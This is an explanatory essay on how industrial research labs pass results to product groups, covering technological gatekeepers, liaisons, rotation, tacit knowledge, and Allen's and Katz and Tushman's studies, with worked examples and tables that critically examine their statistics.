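# Technological gatekeepers, liaison roles and researcher rotation in industrial labs

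## Why research results need people to carry them into products

A company with its own research laboratory has to get the laboratory's findings into its products. Three kinds of employees help do this. Technological gatekeepers are engineers whom colleagues habitually consult, liaisons are staff whom managers appoint to link two groups, and rotating researchers change departments, sometimes bringing their work with them. Management scholars have studied these people since at least the 1960s, mostly in large manufacturing companies. AI developers now face a related choice when they decide where their safety researchers should work.

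Transfer is the use, by a product or operating group, of a method or technology that a research group in the same company developed. The receiving group is the development, manufacturing or product team meant to use it. A report that nobody uses does not count as transfer, nor does a prototype that the receiving group admired but put aside. Gruber and Marquis (1968), in *Research on the Human Factor in the Transfer of Technology*, also judged transfer by whether the technology was used. They gave the example of a Bell Telephone Laboratories project on millimetre-wave transmission that advanced technically for 30 years without being used. A writer they cite called it a "serious failure" because the economic need for it had not appeared.

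### How companies divide the work

In *External Communication and Project Performance*, Katz and Tushman (1979) studied the research and development site of a large American corporation and worked with its managers to sort the projects into four kinds. Basic research looks for knowledge with a broad range of uses. Applied research creates and evaluates new concepts for a particular problem but does not develop them for operational use. Development combines workable concepts into a distinctly new product or process, and technical service makes existing products cheaper or better. Outside the laboratory, manufacturing has to make the product thousands of times at a tolerable cost, and product groups decide what to sell and when.

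Most American research and development spending goes to development. Organisations of all kinds spent $625 billion on experimental development in 2023 and $138 billion on basic research, according to *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*, from the federal National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES). Businesses performed $722 billion of research and development that year, according to NCSES's *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion*.

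The people on either side of these borders often work in different buildings and almost always on different timescales. OpenStax's *Intergroup Behavior and Performance*, a textbook chapter, describes a typical pattern in which the research department sets scientific goals and looks years ahead, marketing looks to the short term, and production falls somewhere between. Researchers also earn credit for something new, while production managers earn it for shipping on time, which an unfamiliar method puts at risk.

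### What a written report leaves out

Writing up a result and moving on to the next problem fails to hand it over, partly because some of the knowledge involved is tacit. The sociologist Collins (2001) defined tacit knowledge as knowledge or abilities that scientists can pass on by personal contact but cannot put, or have not put, into formulae, diagrams or instructions.

Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how seven British laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that runs at atmospheric pressure and that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. The case is useful because it is easy to tell whether a laboratory has built a laser that fires. Nobody Collins spoke to had built one from written sources alone, though several people had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or somebody had moved between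 the two. Four of the twelve links on his map of who learned from whom involved a long-term move.

The missing detail could be very small. In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins described people who tried to build a laser from a circuit diagram. They naturally set the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead to the top electrode so long that its inductance was too high for the laser to work. People who had visited a working laboratory had seen the metal frame that held the capacitor up near the electrode, and they built one too.

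Written guidance could also be stricter than necessary. One source laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very exactly. One group found the machining impossible. Another succeeded with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American group succeeded with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

Researchers writing for colleagues in their own company have less reason to hold back than the scientists Collins studied. Those scientists worked in laboratories that belonged to separate organisations, some of the laboratories saw each other as rivals, and a few scientists admitted that they answered visitors' questions truthfully while volunteering nothing. But the source laboratories did not know which features of the laser mattered, so they could not have put that into a report even if they had wanted to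 share everything.

Even knowledge that a researcher can put into words may be misunderstood by the people who receive it. People who work together develop a shorthand that saves them time but that outsiders misread. Katz and Tushman called this problem communication impedance, the loss of meaning when groups with different technical languages and assumptions talk to each other. A chemist may call a coating "stable" because it does not decompose in the jar, while a production engineer may take the word to mean that the coating comes out the same in every batch. The two can agree in a meeting that the coating is stable and each misunderstand what the other meant.

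How much meaning is lost depends on the work. Universal tasks, such as basic science, have much the same definition everywhere, so physicists from different companies can talk to each other with little trouble. Local tasks are defined by one company's products and habits. Thomas Allen, the MIT professor whose studies started much of this research, describes science as universal and technology as local in his lecture slides, *Knowledge Management*. He adds that departments within a single company also define technical problems in terms of their own culture.

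When a good result goes unused, managers tend to blame motives, such as jealousy between divisions or a dislike of anything "not invented here". Szulanski (1996), in *Exploring Internal Stickiness*, tested that explanation with 271 questionnaires about 122 transfers of working practices inside eight companies. In his statistical model, the largest barrier was the receiving unit's lack of the background knowledge it needed to absorb the practice (a weight of 0.53), followed by uncertainty about why the practice worked (0.34) and a distant, laborious relationship between the two units (0.33). Lack of motivation had a weight of 0.18 for the receiving unit and 0.05 for the source, though Szulanski thought his sample was too small to trust any but the three largest figures.

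He counted a poor relationship as a knowledge barrier, which is debatable because people who get on badly may also be less willing to help. The transfers he studied were between similar units and involved practices already in daily use somewhere in the company. A laboratory result has no such record, so reluctance may well matter more in transferring one.

### One result, four routes

Suppose Ana, a chemist in a dishwasher company's central laboratory, develops a coating that keeps limescale off heating elements. She writes down the recipe, thickness and baking temperature for the heater team at the factory. Her sink is next to her bench, so she has always dipped the metal while it is still warm from washing, and she doesn't think to mention this. The coating peels within a month if it is applied to cold metal.

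**Gatekeeper.** A boundary spanner is anyone whose contacts cross the border of a group or company, by habit or by appointment. A technological gatekeeper is a boundary spanner who has many technical contacts inside and outside the group and passes on what he or she learns. In the heater team this is Ben, though nobody appointed him. He hears about the coating from Ana over lunch, realises that it could make the descaling cycle unnecessary, and explains it to his colleagues in those terms. The heater engineers do all the trial work, and Ana stays with her research. When the coating peels, the team learns about the warm metal only if Ben thinks to take someone to Ana's bench.

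A liaison is someone managers formally assign to link a research group with a receiving group. Carla goes to both groups' meetings, carries samples and questions between them, and chases the answers. The heater engineers still adapt the coating, with Ana's advice. Collins reported in his 1985 book *Changing Order* that no scientist built a working TEA laser using only information from a middleman who had not built one. Carla would be that kind of middleman if she only relayed messages, but she can avoid this by getting Ana and the heater engineers to work together at the same sink.

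**Rotation** is the planned movement of staff between functions, either for a fixed period or permanently. Researchers **move with the technology** when they transfer to the receiving group along with the work they developed. Ana, for example, spends a year at the factory and does much of the adaptation herself. The engineers beside her notice that she dips the metal while it is warm, as she always has. During that year, the laboratory has to work without her.

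Rotation can also happen before there is a result to transfer. If a heater engineer had spent a year in the laboratory before the coating existed, she would have had nothing to bring back at the time, but she would have known whom to call later. Allen's slides outline how someone who moves to another group keeps contacts in the old one and can refer new colleagues to them.

Embedding means placing a specialist in the daily work of another team, whether or not the reporting line changes. Dev, a coatings specialist, sits with the heater team permanently. He talks to the heater engineers all day and to Ana now and then, and he fits her coating to the product himself. Next year he will do the same with something else, because he brings a specialty rather than a single result. One argument for embedding is proximity. In Allen's measurements, the chance that two engineers discuss technical work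 in a given week falls steeply as the distance between their desks grows. The same effect makes Dev less likely to talk with colleagues at the laboratory he left.

Companies mix these arrangements, and they also have tools that don't depend on any particular person. *Approaches and Factors Affecting Technology Transfer*, a section of a handbook on managing research, lists "organizational link-pins" and procedures alongside the movement of people and joint teams, using a scheme that Roberts and Frohman published in 1978.

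Haas (2015), in *Crowding at the frontier*, reviewed 113 publications and found that several used "gatekeeper", "boundary spanner" and sometimes "knowledge broker" interchangeably. She also cites an older list of twelve names for people who span boundaries. A study with "gatekeeper" in its title may therefore concern people whom managers appointed, which is worth checking before comparing its results with those of other studies.

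### Knowledge coming in and results going out

If Ana got the idea for her coating from a university chemist's conference talk, knowledge crossed two borders, first from outside the company into the laboratory and later, as a coating, from the laboratory to the factory. Somebody who is very good at bringing knowledge in can still be no use at all in getting results out.

Most gatekeeper studies measured the flow of information into the company. Katz and Tushman asked 345 professionals to list everyone they had talked to about work on one randomly chosen day a week for fifteen weeks. To count as a gatekeeper, a person had to be in the top fifth both for contacts within the department and for contacts outside the company, which included universities, consultants, professional societies, suppliers and customers. Conversations with the rest of the corporation were tallied separately and did not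 count toward either requirement. By that rule, Ben is not a gatekeeper, because his useful lunches all take place inside the company.

Gatekeepers' skill at bringing in outside knowledge may also help move a laboratory's results into a factory, since communication is difficult across both boundaries and translation helps at both. But a factory, unlike a university, has a production schedule that a new method can disrupt and managers who can order or forbid a trial. Evidence that gatekeepers help a laboratory learn from the outside world is therefore only indirect support for the idea that they help a factory adopt the laboratory's work.

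Nochur and Allen (1992), in *Do nominated boundary spanners become effective technological gatekeepers?*, studied people whom a company had assigned to move technology from its research centre to its operating units. *Managing internal technology transfer in complex product development* compares three cases from electrical equipment and telecommunications.

### Measuring transfer

The obvious measure is the transfer rate, the share of research results that a receiving group adopts. If a laboratory produces 20 results and product groups adopt five, the rate is 25 percent.

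Working out that fraction is harder, because someone has to decide what counts as one result, how long to wait, and when adoption has happened. Szulanski divided a transfer into four stages: the run-up to the decision, the work before the first day of use, the period of fixing problems until performance is satisfactory, and routine use. Ana's coating, on trial on one production line, has passed the first day of use but may never become routine. Failures also leave few traces. Szulanski acknowledged that his sample missed most problematic and aborted transfers, so his data can help explain what makes a transfer difficult but cannot show how often transfers happen.

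Most researchers therefore measure something else:

- **Managers' ratings** are easy to collect and allow comparison between projects. But a manager who rates a project's performance is judging much besides transfer, and may favour the team that keeps him informed.
- **Adoption reports** come closer, since they record whether people say they use a result. The laboratory and the factory may disagree about that. Szulanski sent questionnaires to the source, the recipient and a third party to get a balanced view.
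- **Patents** count inventions. In Gruber and Marquis's terms an invention becomes an innovation only when somebody uses it to meet a demand.
- **Contact counts** show who talks to whom. Katz and Tushman got a 93 percent response, and both parties mentioned 68 percent of the conversations reported within the laboratory; they had no way to check contacts outside it. Collins's objection goes deeper: people often do not know where they picked up a tacit skill, so a list of remembered contacts can miss the one that mattered.

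Allen's slides use another indicator, the number of engineering changes made after a design reaches manufacturing, where fewer changes suggest a cleaner handover. This measures only handovers that took place, not results that never left the laboratory. Rotation is also difficult to study because the research requires personnel records, which companies are reluctant to release, according to Tuck School of Business' *The Nuances of Knowledge Transfer*.

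An invented comparison shows how far the substitutes can stray. Two laboratories of equal size, North and South, serve the same factories:

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with product groups per week | 400 | 100 |
| Managers' average rating, out of 5 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Patents in the year | 12 | 4 |
| Research results finished in the year | 20 | 10 |
| Results in use two years later | 2 | 4 |
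| Transfer rate | 10% | 40% |

North's researchers have 400 conversations with the factories, but 380 of them concern faults in products already on sale or the date of the next meeting. The factory managers rate North highly because they are grateful for help with the faults. South's researchers have only 100 conversations with the factories, but 60 are about getting a new result to work on the line. Ranking the labs by contacts, ratings or patents would still put North first.

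The rate can also mislead. If North counts only the three results it formally offered to a product group, its rate rises to 67 percent even though nothing in the factories has changed. South could have reached its 40 percent by attempting only what the factories had already asked for.

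## How gatekeepers were discovered in engineering laboratories, 1963–1977

The word "gatekeeper" came to the study of laboratories from research on food. During the Second World War, American officials wanted families to eat more of the cheap cuts they usually refused, such as kidneys and hearts, and the psychologist Kurt Lewin studied how food gets to the table. It moves through channels, such as from the shop to the larder to the stove, and at several points somebody decides whether it goes further. Lewin called these points gates. In most of the households he studied, the wife controlled them, so a campaign to change the family's diet had to persuade her first. In 1947 he suggested that news moves through a group in much the same way.

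Haas, who traces the term, points out that Lewin's gatekeeper controls information and makes decisions. Some later writers kept that meaning, but those who studied laboratories mostly dropped it. Ben had no power to keep Ana's coating from the heater team, because his colleagues could have walked over to her bench even if he had said nothing.

The idea of a well-informed colleague who passes information on owes more to a study of voters. Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet interviewed people in Erie County, Ohio, several times during the 1940 presidential campaign. They expected newspapers and radio to change votes, but voters more often mentioned conversations with people they knew. Some of those people followed the campaign closely in the media. Lazarsfeld and his colleagues proposed that ideas often flow first from the media to these "opinion leaders" and then to everyone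 else, which became known as the two-step flow of communication.

### Two companies, one problem

Thomas Allen began studying engineers at work in 1963, initially with NASA funding. In *The Differential Performance of Information Channels in the Transfer of Technology*, Allen (1966) asked which sources of information lead to good solutions. Nobody had a satisfactory absolute measure of a research project's quality, but a competent judge can usually tell which of two answers to the same problem is better. Psychologists use this by giving many people the same puzzle. Allen could not afford to hire several teams of engineers to work on one problem, so he looked for cases where the government had already given the same problem to two or three companies.

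He found nine such problems, which accounted for 19 projects. Most involved space, including a vehicle for travelling on the moon, a small rocket engine for steering manned spacecraft, and a large antenna for tracking distant probes.

For each problem, Allen split the government's statement of work into subproblems, such as the power supply, and checked the split with the official who had written the statement. He gave the lead engineer on each subproblem a form listing the possible approaches. Every week the engineer circled the probability that each approach would eventually be chosen. An engineer torn between two approaches would circle 0.5 for both. The form had blank lines for approaches that nobody had thought of at the start.

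After the project ended, Allen graphed the weekly probabilities and showed the graph to the engineer, who used it to recall why he had changed his mind. Allen recorded the source of each idea. Finally, the government's technical monitor for the contracts confidentially rated each company's work on each subproblem.

One subproblem was to design a device to sense which way the large antenna was pointing. The government had suggested three approaches. Both companies rejected all three, and each came up with two new ones, one because the current favourite had run into problems and the other because new information had arrived.

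The engineers' interviews yielded 706 messages that had suggested a solution and that Allen could trace to a source. If one idea reached an engineer by several routes, Allen gave each route equal credit. The two right-hand columns below cover the 27 subproblems where one company's solution was rated higher than another's. A solution could draw on more than one source, so those columns add up to more than 27.

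| Source | Messages | Share of messages | Accepted by the engineer | Used in higher-rated solutions | Used in lower-rated solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis and experiment | 216 | 31% | 33% | 12 | 14 |
| Customer agency | 132 | 19% | 31% | 15 | 12 |
| Vendors | 101 | 14% | 33% | 8 | 8 |
| Outside experts | 67 | 9% | 48% | 2 | 7 |
| Engineer's own experience | 56 | 8% | 30% | 3 | 3 |
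| Literature | 53 | 8% | 40% | 3 | 6 |
| Colleagues elsewhere in the laboratory | 44 | 6% | 55% | 6 | 4 |
| The company's other research | 37 | 5% | 54% | 6 | 2 |

"Outside experts" here means consultants, paid or unpaid, and officials from agencies other than the customer. Engineers accepted nearly half of their ideas, a much higher share than they accepted from vendors or the customer. But outside experts had contributed to seven of the lower-rated solutions and only two of the higher-rated ones.

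Allen was struck that the sources engineers used most were the ones whose ideas they accepted least. Vendors and the customer together supplied a third of the messages, and the engineers rejected about two-thirds of those. This may be less wasteful than it looks, because rejecting an unsolicited suggestion takes little effort, and the customer's suggestions often came with the contract whether the engineers wanted them or not, as in the antenna case.

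Only one of the nine problems was basic science, an investigation of how to pass a signal between two light beams. The physicists who worked on it got 18 of their 35 messages from the literature and none from vendors or the customer. One pair of projects is too few to generalise from, but the contrast is what one would expect from Allen's later distinction between universal science and local technology.

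The table's last row is the closest this study came to measuring transfer, because it counts ideas that engineers took from other projects in their own laboratory. Engineers accepted more than half of these messages, of which there were only 37, and the messages contributed to six of the higher-rated solutions and two of the lower-rated ones. However, all of this happened inside a laboratory, so no factory had to stop a production line to try out an idea.

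The small counts leave the result open to doubt. Allen reports a one-sided significance level of 0.03 for the difference between seven and two, and he could justify a one-sided test because an earlier study had led him to predict the direction. A two-sided version gives about 0.07. The comparison excludes another 55 subproblems because their ratings were tied or missing. The judges may also have had a stake in the result, since their own agencies had supplied ideas for many of the solutions they rated.

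Allen found the same pattern when he looked at every approach the engineers had considered, including those they dropped. Outside experts had suggested 15 percent of the approaches considered by teams with the lower-rated solution and 5.9 percent of those considered by teams with the higher-rated one. For the company's other research, the figures were 3.5 and 15 percent, respectively. This makes it less likely that the result depended on one or two lucky choices, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the same engineers were working on the same 27 subproblems.

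Allen's earlier study with Donald Marquis, which covered 15 competitions for government research contracts, provides better support. In 14 of the 15, teams that relied more on people outside their laboratory tended to write technically weaker proposals. The average correlation was a modest −0.30.

### Why outside advice went with worse work

Allen thought the teams that sought outside help in the contract competitions most likely did poor work because they lacked the necessary knowledge to begin with. Laboratories with smaller technical staffs had gone outside more often, and he did not believe that talking to an expert makes a design worse. But outside help should have made up for some of the missing knowledge, as help from colleagues inside the laboratory seemed to, and Allen doubted that outside experts were any less well informed.

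Allen's explanation was an "impedance" at the organisation's border, which Katz and Tushman later called communication impedance. He called a group's own shorthand a "coding scheme", and thought the trouble was worse when two groups did not realise that their schemes differed.

A study by the sociologist Warren Hagstrom appeared to contradict Allen. Among 179 prominent academic researchers, those who talked more with people outside their own department published more papers. The association was strong, at 0.85 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.42 for talk inside the department. Allen replied that Hagstrom had counted only conversations within the researcher's own discipline. University mathematicians share a coding scheme with other mathematicians wherever they work, and may have less in common with a colleague down the corridor, whereas engineers in a company learn the company's scheme.

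This reply came after the fact, and a count of published papers is a very different measure from a customer's opinion of a rocket engine. But the reply led Allen to a testable prediction, that scientists talking across disciplines would also lose some of the meaning.

If the trouble lies in translation, people who know both coding schemes should be able to help. Allen ended the 1966 paper by suggesting that outside information gets into a laboratory most efficiently in two steps, through a few such people, whom he called "technological gatekeepers". He wrote only of their "possible existence", because the paired projects had shown which channels ideas came through but not that a particular group of people relayed them.

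### Finding the people in the middle

Stephen Cohen, who had been a research assistant on the paired projects, joined Allen in looking for gatekeepers. They first presented their work in an MIT working paper, *Information flow in R & D laboratories* (Allen and Cohen, 1968), and a journal article followed in 1969. They used a modified form of sociometry, a technique in which researchers ask everyone in a group to name the people they deal with and then draw the answers as a map. A person named by many others is called a "star".

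Allen and Cohen mapped who talked to whom about technical matters in two laboratories. The patterns reflected both social ties and the way managers had divided up the work. The "stars", who supplied other people with information, either made more use of people outside the organisation than their colleagues did or read more of the literature, so a star might read a great deal but know few outsiders. The usual description of a gatekeeper as someone who does both slightly simplifies this finding.

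Maps of this kind can make an important engineer look more central than he is. Allen, Lee and Tushman (1977), in *The Relation of Internal Communication and R&D Project Performance*, cite the 1969 article for the finding that people over-report their conversations with colleagues of higher status. In their own study, they tried to reduce this problem by averaging what each person reported with what everyone else reported about that person.

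Allen repeated the comparison in more laboratories and collected the results in *Managing the Flow of Technology* (1977). The publisher credits the book with originating the idea of the gatekeeper, although Allen had already been using the term for more than ten years. MIT OpenCourseWare has charts based on the book that compare "high communicators", the people at the centre of the internal network, with the rest of the staff. The high communicators read significantly more refereed journals in nine of ten laboratories, and in the tenth the difference was not statistically significant. They also had significantly more regular informal contacts outside the organisation in all seven laboratories where Allen compared this.

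This is much firmer evidence than two laboratories could provide. Six laboratories appear in both comparisons, so their results for reading and outside contact can be viewed together. But Allen was comparing group averages, which cannot show whether the keen readers were also the people with many outside friends. The charts also don't show what caused what. An engineer may become popular because he is knowledgeable, and his colleagues may then introduce him to more knowledgeable people.

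The book also helps explain why engineers would want such a colleague. Allen found that they read most at the start of a project and that their reading dropped sharply about a third of the way through. They also consulted colleagues heavily at the start, and again about two-thirds of the way through, when they might need an answer to a specific problem. A colleague who had kept up with the journals could still help them then. Gatekeepers also stayed in touch with each other, so what one of them learned could reach groups where he knew hardly anybody else.

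Allen, J. M. Piepmeier and S. Cooney looked for "international gatekeepers", who connect a laboratory with technical work in other countries. These tended to be engineers or scientists who had worked abroad and come home. Visitors from other countries had plenty of foreign contacts, but they did not know enough people in the host country to pass much on.

### Did the same people keep the role?

A map of a laboratory's communication drawn in one month might show only who happened to be working on a busy project. Taylor (1977), in *A longitudinal analysis of technical communication in research and development*, analysed the communication of 184 engineers in a high-technology laboratory over five years. During that time the organisation's structure changed, engineers received new technical assignments, and groups gained and lost members. Taylor still identified the gatekeepers consistently,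 and information continued to move in two steps, from outside the laboratory to the gatekeepers and then to their colleagues.

This suggests that the role depends more on the person than on the post. If the job had made someone a gatekeeper, reorganising the laboratory should have produced new gatekeepers. Reputation could explain some of the stability, since engineers who have had good advice from someone will probably keep asking him after he changes groups. Taylor's evidence also comes from a single laboratory, and unusually drastic changes in another laboratory might have broken up the pattern.

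### Allen's portrait of the gatekeeper

In his teaching slides, Allen describes gatekeepers as the highest technical performers in the organisation and warns against thinking of them as "just communicators". Colleagues consult them because their answers are good. They have to be reasonably approachable, but they don't have to be sociable. Allen also considers them easy to find, because everybody in the laboratory knows who they are. A manager could probably identify most of them by asking a few engineers whom they go to when they are stuck.

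Most gatekeepers were first-level supervisors or held no supervisory post. Allen seldom found them in higher management, where people have less time for journals and junior engineers may hesitate to bother them with technical questions. More surprisingly, he also seldom found them on the technical ladder, a separate line of promotion that gives engineers higher rank and pay without making them managers. Companies set up such ladders to reward technical excellence. Perhaps they were promoting other people, or perhaps engineers who climbed the ladder ended up with more solitary work and lost touch with the groups they used to help.

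Allen's boldest claim is that management cannot create a gatekeeper. The people he had found took on the role without being told to, and Taylor's results fit the idea that it depends on personal qualities. This does not show that appointing gatekeepers would fail, because observing people who volunteered does not show how well appointed people would do. Nochur and Allen later studied a company that did appoint people to such a role.

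A narrower version of the claim is easier to accept. A manager cannot make an engineer brilliant or order colleagues to trust him, but can pay for his conference trips, give him time to read, and avoid promoting him away from the people who rely on him. None of these studies compared laboratories that did these things with laboratories that did not. Allen also had not shown that having a gatekeeper improved a project's performance, which he and others were only beginning to test in 1977.

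### The distance between desks

Managers do have direct control over where people sit. Allen measured how far apart engineers' workstations were and worked out how likely each pair was to discuss technical matters at least once a week. His chart runs from zero to 100 metres, and most of the fall comes at the near end. Allen, Tomlin and Hauptman (2008), in *Combining organisational and physical location to manage knowledge dissemination*, give the rule that the probability declines as the inverse square of the distance. In symbols, with P for the probability, d for the distance and k for a constant that depends on the workplace:

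P = k / d²

Doubling the distance therefore cuts the probability to a quarter. Suppose two engineers who sit 10 metres apart have an 8 percent chance of talking about their work in a given week. At 20 metres the chance falls to 2 percent, and at 40 metres to 0.5 percent, or about one conversation every four years. The rule can only be approximate, because at very short distances it would produce probabilities above 100 percent, and colleagues 40 metres apart who are working on the same valve will talk more often than it predicts.

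Companies usually seat people who work together near each other, so some of the apparent effect of distance must come from shared work. Allen dealt with this in part by drawing separate curves for pairs in the same department and pairs in different departments. The probability of communication fell with distance in both. Allen and colleagues add that two engineers at neighbouring desks may rarely talk about work if they have no other connection and no reason to.

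When a company's laboratory and factory are on different sites, distance and departmental boundaries both reduce communication between them. Ana and the heater engineers are too far apart to run into each other, and they belong to different groups with different things to talk about. Rearranging the desks inside the laboratory would solve neither problem, and Allen came to regard moving people between groups as the most effective way to transfer knowledge.

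## Whether projects with gatekeepers did better, 1977–1983

Ralph Katz of MIT and Michael Tushman of Columbia University compared projects with and without gatekeepers to find out whether gatekeepers improved a project's performance. When they circulated their working paper in July 1979, they could find "virtually no direct evidence" either way. They published the final version in the journal *Management Science* in 1980.

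### One laboratory, 61 projects

The research and development site that Katz and Tushman studied employed 735 people, 345 of them professionals, and was separate from the rest of the corporation. It had seven departments and 61 projects, and each professional worked on only one project. Katz and Tushman learned who talked to whom from lists of conversations that the professionals kept for 15 weeks.

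Staff also said which kind of work best described their project and estimated how much of the project fell into each category. Katz and Tushman averaged the answers and classified 14 projects as research, 23 as development and 23 as technical service. One of the research subjects was the physics of glass.

Katz and Tushman interviewed the seven department managers and two laboratory directors separately and asked each to rate, from one to seven, the overall technical performance of every project he knew well enough to judge. The managers could consider schedule, cost, innovativeness, adaptability and cooperation with other parts of the company. An average of 4.7 managers rated each project, and they agreed fairly well (the averaged scores had a reliability of 0.81, where 1 is perfect).

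Gatekeepers had to be in the top fifth, or 69 of the 345 staff, for contacts both inside the department and outside the company. About 14 people (4 percent) would qualify if the two kinds of contact were unrelated, and all 69 would if they always went together. Katz and Tushman (1982), in *A Longitudinal Study of the Effects of Boundary Spanning and Project Supervision*, counted 15 gatekeepers among the project supervisors and mentioned five other teams in which an ordinary member was the gatekeeper. The total of 20 is not many more than the 14 expected by chance.

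About 49 of the 69 people with the most outside contacts were not among those who talked most with their own department. A manager who looked for gatekeepers by counting conference trips would therefore mostly pick people who weren't gatekeepers. Katz and Tushman cite earlier studies in which people with many outside contacts were often isolated at work and performed poorly.

A quarter of the 61 supervisors were gatekeepers, compared with about one in fifty of the other professionals. So when Katz and Tushman compared projects with and without a gatekeeper, they were largely comparing supervisors who were gatekeepers with supervisors who were not. Ben, who has no authority over the heater team, would have been an unusual gatekeeper at this laboratory.

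### Opposite results for research and development

Overall, projects with gatekeepers did not score noticeably better. The 20 that had one averaged 4.70 out of 7 and the 40 that did not averaged 4.53, a small gap given that scores had a standard deviation of about 0.7. The picture changed when Katz and Tushman separated the three kinds of work:

| Kind of project | With a gatekeeper | Without | Correlation between having a gatekeeper and the rating |
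|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 5 | 9 | −0.47 |
| Development | 8 | 15 | 0.51 |
| Technical service | 7 | 16 | No significant relation |

Squaring the correlation of 0.51 gives 0.26, so the presence of a gatekeeper accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the development ratings, a large share for a single fact about a project. In a conference version of the study, *The Influence of Gatekeepers on Project Performance in a Major R&D Facility* (1980), Katz and Tushman also tested whether the effect of having a gatekeeper differed between the three kinds of work. If the effect were the same in all three, a difference as large as the one they found would occur by chance less than 1% of the time (F = 4.73).

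The results for each kind of work are less certain, especially for research. Katz and Tushman report significance levels below 0.01 for development and below 0.05 for research, which match one-sided tests. One-sided tests are defensible because they had predicted the direction of each result, but two-sided tests would give about 0.013 for development and 0.09 for research. Only five research projects had a gatekeeper, and one or two that performed poorly could have produced much of the negative correlation.

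### Local and universal work

Katz and Tushman had predicted that research and development would differ because development tasks are local and research tasks are universal. Suppose two dishwasher companies both want a heater that resists limescale. One looks for a coating that its existing oven can bake, and the other looks for a washing cycle that rinses the heater more often. A consultant who knows the second company could give the first excellent advice for solving the second's problem. The first company's engineers might not notice the mismatch, or might dismiss all the advice even though part of it was useful. A gatekeeper who understands both the consultant and the oven can identify the useful part.

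A physicist who phones a physicist at another company needs a gatekeeper's help less, so a research project might manage without a gatekeeper. That doesn't explain why a project would do worse with one. Katz and Tushman suggest that gatekeepers might have hindered their research colleagues' own contact with outsiders. Perhaps researchers stop phoning their peers when someone else seems to be doing it for them, but five projects are too few to tell.

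Katz and Tushman also inferred communication impedance from the kind of project, without measuring how local anyone's vocabulary was or how often people misunderstood each other. Research and development differ in many other ways. The contrast was also narrower than the labels suggest. *Communication Patterns, Project Performance and Task Characteristics* (Katz and Tushman, 1979), a companion paper on the same projects, reports that none could be classed as purely basic research. The "universal" projects were doing applied research for a manufacturer.

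Technical service is a bigger problem for the theory. Improving an existing product is among the most local kinds of engineering work, so gatekeepers should have helped there too. Katz and Tushman suggested afterwards that senior managers understand the mature technology used in technical service well enough to pass on any news themselves, whereas the technology in development changes too quickly for that. On this revised account, gatekeepers matter when work is both local and changing quickly.

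That is plausible, but they did not test it, and the companion paper complicates it. In that paper, technical service projects did better when a few members handled most of the contact with outside professionals, which looks like evidence for go-betweens. These members were not necessarily gatekeepers, since they may have talked little to their colleagues, and some may have been the projects' managers. However, in the gatekeeper study, technical service projects scored lower when supervisors who were not gatekeepers had more outside contact (a correlation of −0.34).

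*Technology transfer as a function of position in the spectrum* (Allen, Tushman and Lee, 1978; journal publication 1979) had also compared research, development and technical service. According to *Exploring the Dynamics of Dual Ladders* (Katz, Tushman and Allen, 1990), it found that contact with outside researchers mattered most in applied research, while contact with marketing, manufacturing and finance mattered most in development. This fits the idea that different work needs different contacts, but Katz and Tushman regarded it as only indirect evidence that gatekeepers improve performance.

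### Whether gatekeepers helped colleagues talk to outsiders

A gatekeeper can pass on what he hears, or he can help his colleagues hear it for themselves. Ben might take a heater engineer to a coatings supplier, tell her beforehand which questions to ask, and explain afterwards what the supplier meant.

If gatekeepers only relayed information, outside contact by the other members of a development project should have been as unhelpful as it was on projects without a gatekeeper. Katz and Tushman tested this by measuring how a project's rating varied with its members' outside contact, first counting the whole team and then excluding the gatekeeper. On projects without a gatekeeper, they excluded the supervisor instead.

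| Kind of project | With a gatekeeper: whole team | Leaving out the gatekeeper | Without a gatekeeper: whole team | Leaving out the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Development | 0.31 | 0.55 | −0.45 | −0.21 |
| Technical service | 0.31 | 0.64 | −0.19 | −0.03 |

In development projects with a gatekeeper, more outside contact by the other members was associated with higher ratings (a correlation of 0.55). Katz and Tushman concluded that gatekeepers probably trained their colleagues and directed their outside contacts, as well as bringing in information themselves. The result is consistent with that conclusion, but it comes from only eight projects. A standard test comparing it with the correlation of −0.21 for projects without a gatekeeper gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.12. Katz and Tushman also did not directly observe gatekeepers coaching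 colleagues.

The table also suggests that outside contact did ordinary engineers little harm, even without a gatekeeper. Leaving out the supervisor cuts the correlation for development projects from −0.45 to −0.21 and the one for technical service to almost nothing. Most of the negative association came from the supervisors, whose own outside contact correlated at −0.51 with the ratings of development projects. Katz and Tushman took this to mean that a supervisor cannot stand in for a gatekeeper. But a supervisor whose project is failing also has good reason to phone suppliers and consultants. Allen similarly thought that the weaker teams in his contract competitions had turned to outsiders because they lacked knowledge.

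### Careers and turnover

About five years after collecting the contact records, Katz and Tushman went back to see what had become of everyone. In the meantime, the company had introduced a technical ladder. Katz and Tushman (1981), in *An Investigation Into the Managerial Roles and Career Paths of Gatekeepers*, traced the supervisors:

| Position after five years | Supervisors who had been gatekeepers (15) | Other supervisors (43) |
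|---|---|---|
| Promoted into management | 11 | 16 |
| Promoted on the technical ladder | 1 | 12 |
| Not promoted | 0 | 7 |
| Left the company | 3 | 8 |

The one gatekeeper on the technical ladder had first gone into management and had not done well there.

This helps explain why Allen seldom found gatekeepers on the technical ladder. At this company, managers had put people who weren't gatekeepers on it. Before their promotion, supervisors who went up the technical ladder had averaged about 40 conversations a week inside the company, compared with more than 70 for those who went into management, so the difference existed before the ladder could isolate them. The company was also moving its gatekeepers away from the engineers who consulted them, and Katz and Tushman warned in 1982 that gatekeepers who got too far from the technical staff might lose their usefulness.

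Engineers who had worked under gatekeepers were less likely to have left. In *The Influence of Boundary Spanning Supervision on the Turnover and Promotion*, a revised version of the turnover study, Katz and Tushman (1982) report that 16 percent of these engineers had left, compared with 30 percent of those whose supervisors had no unusual pattern of contacts. The rate was highest, at 38 percent, among engineers under "internal liaisons". These were supervisors who had many contacts in their own department and elsewhere in the company but did not qualify as gatekeepers; nobody had appointed them as liaisons.

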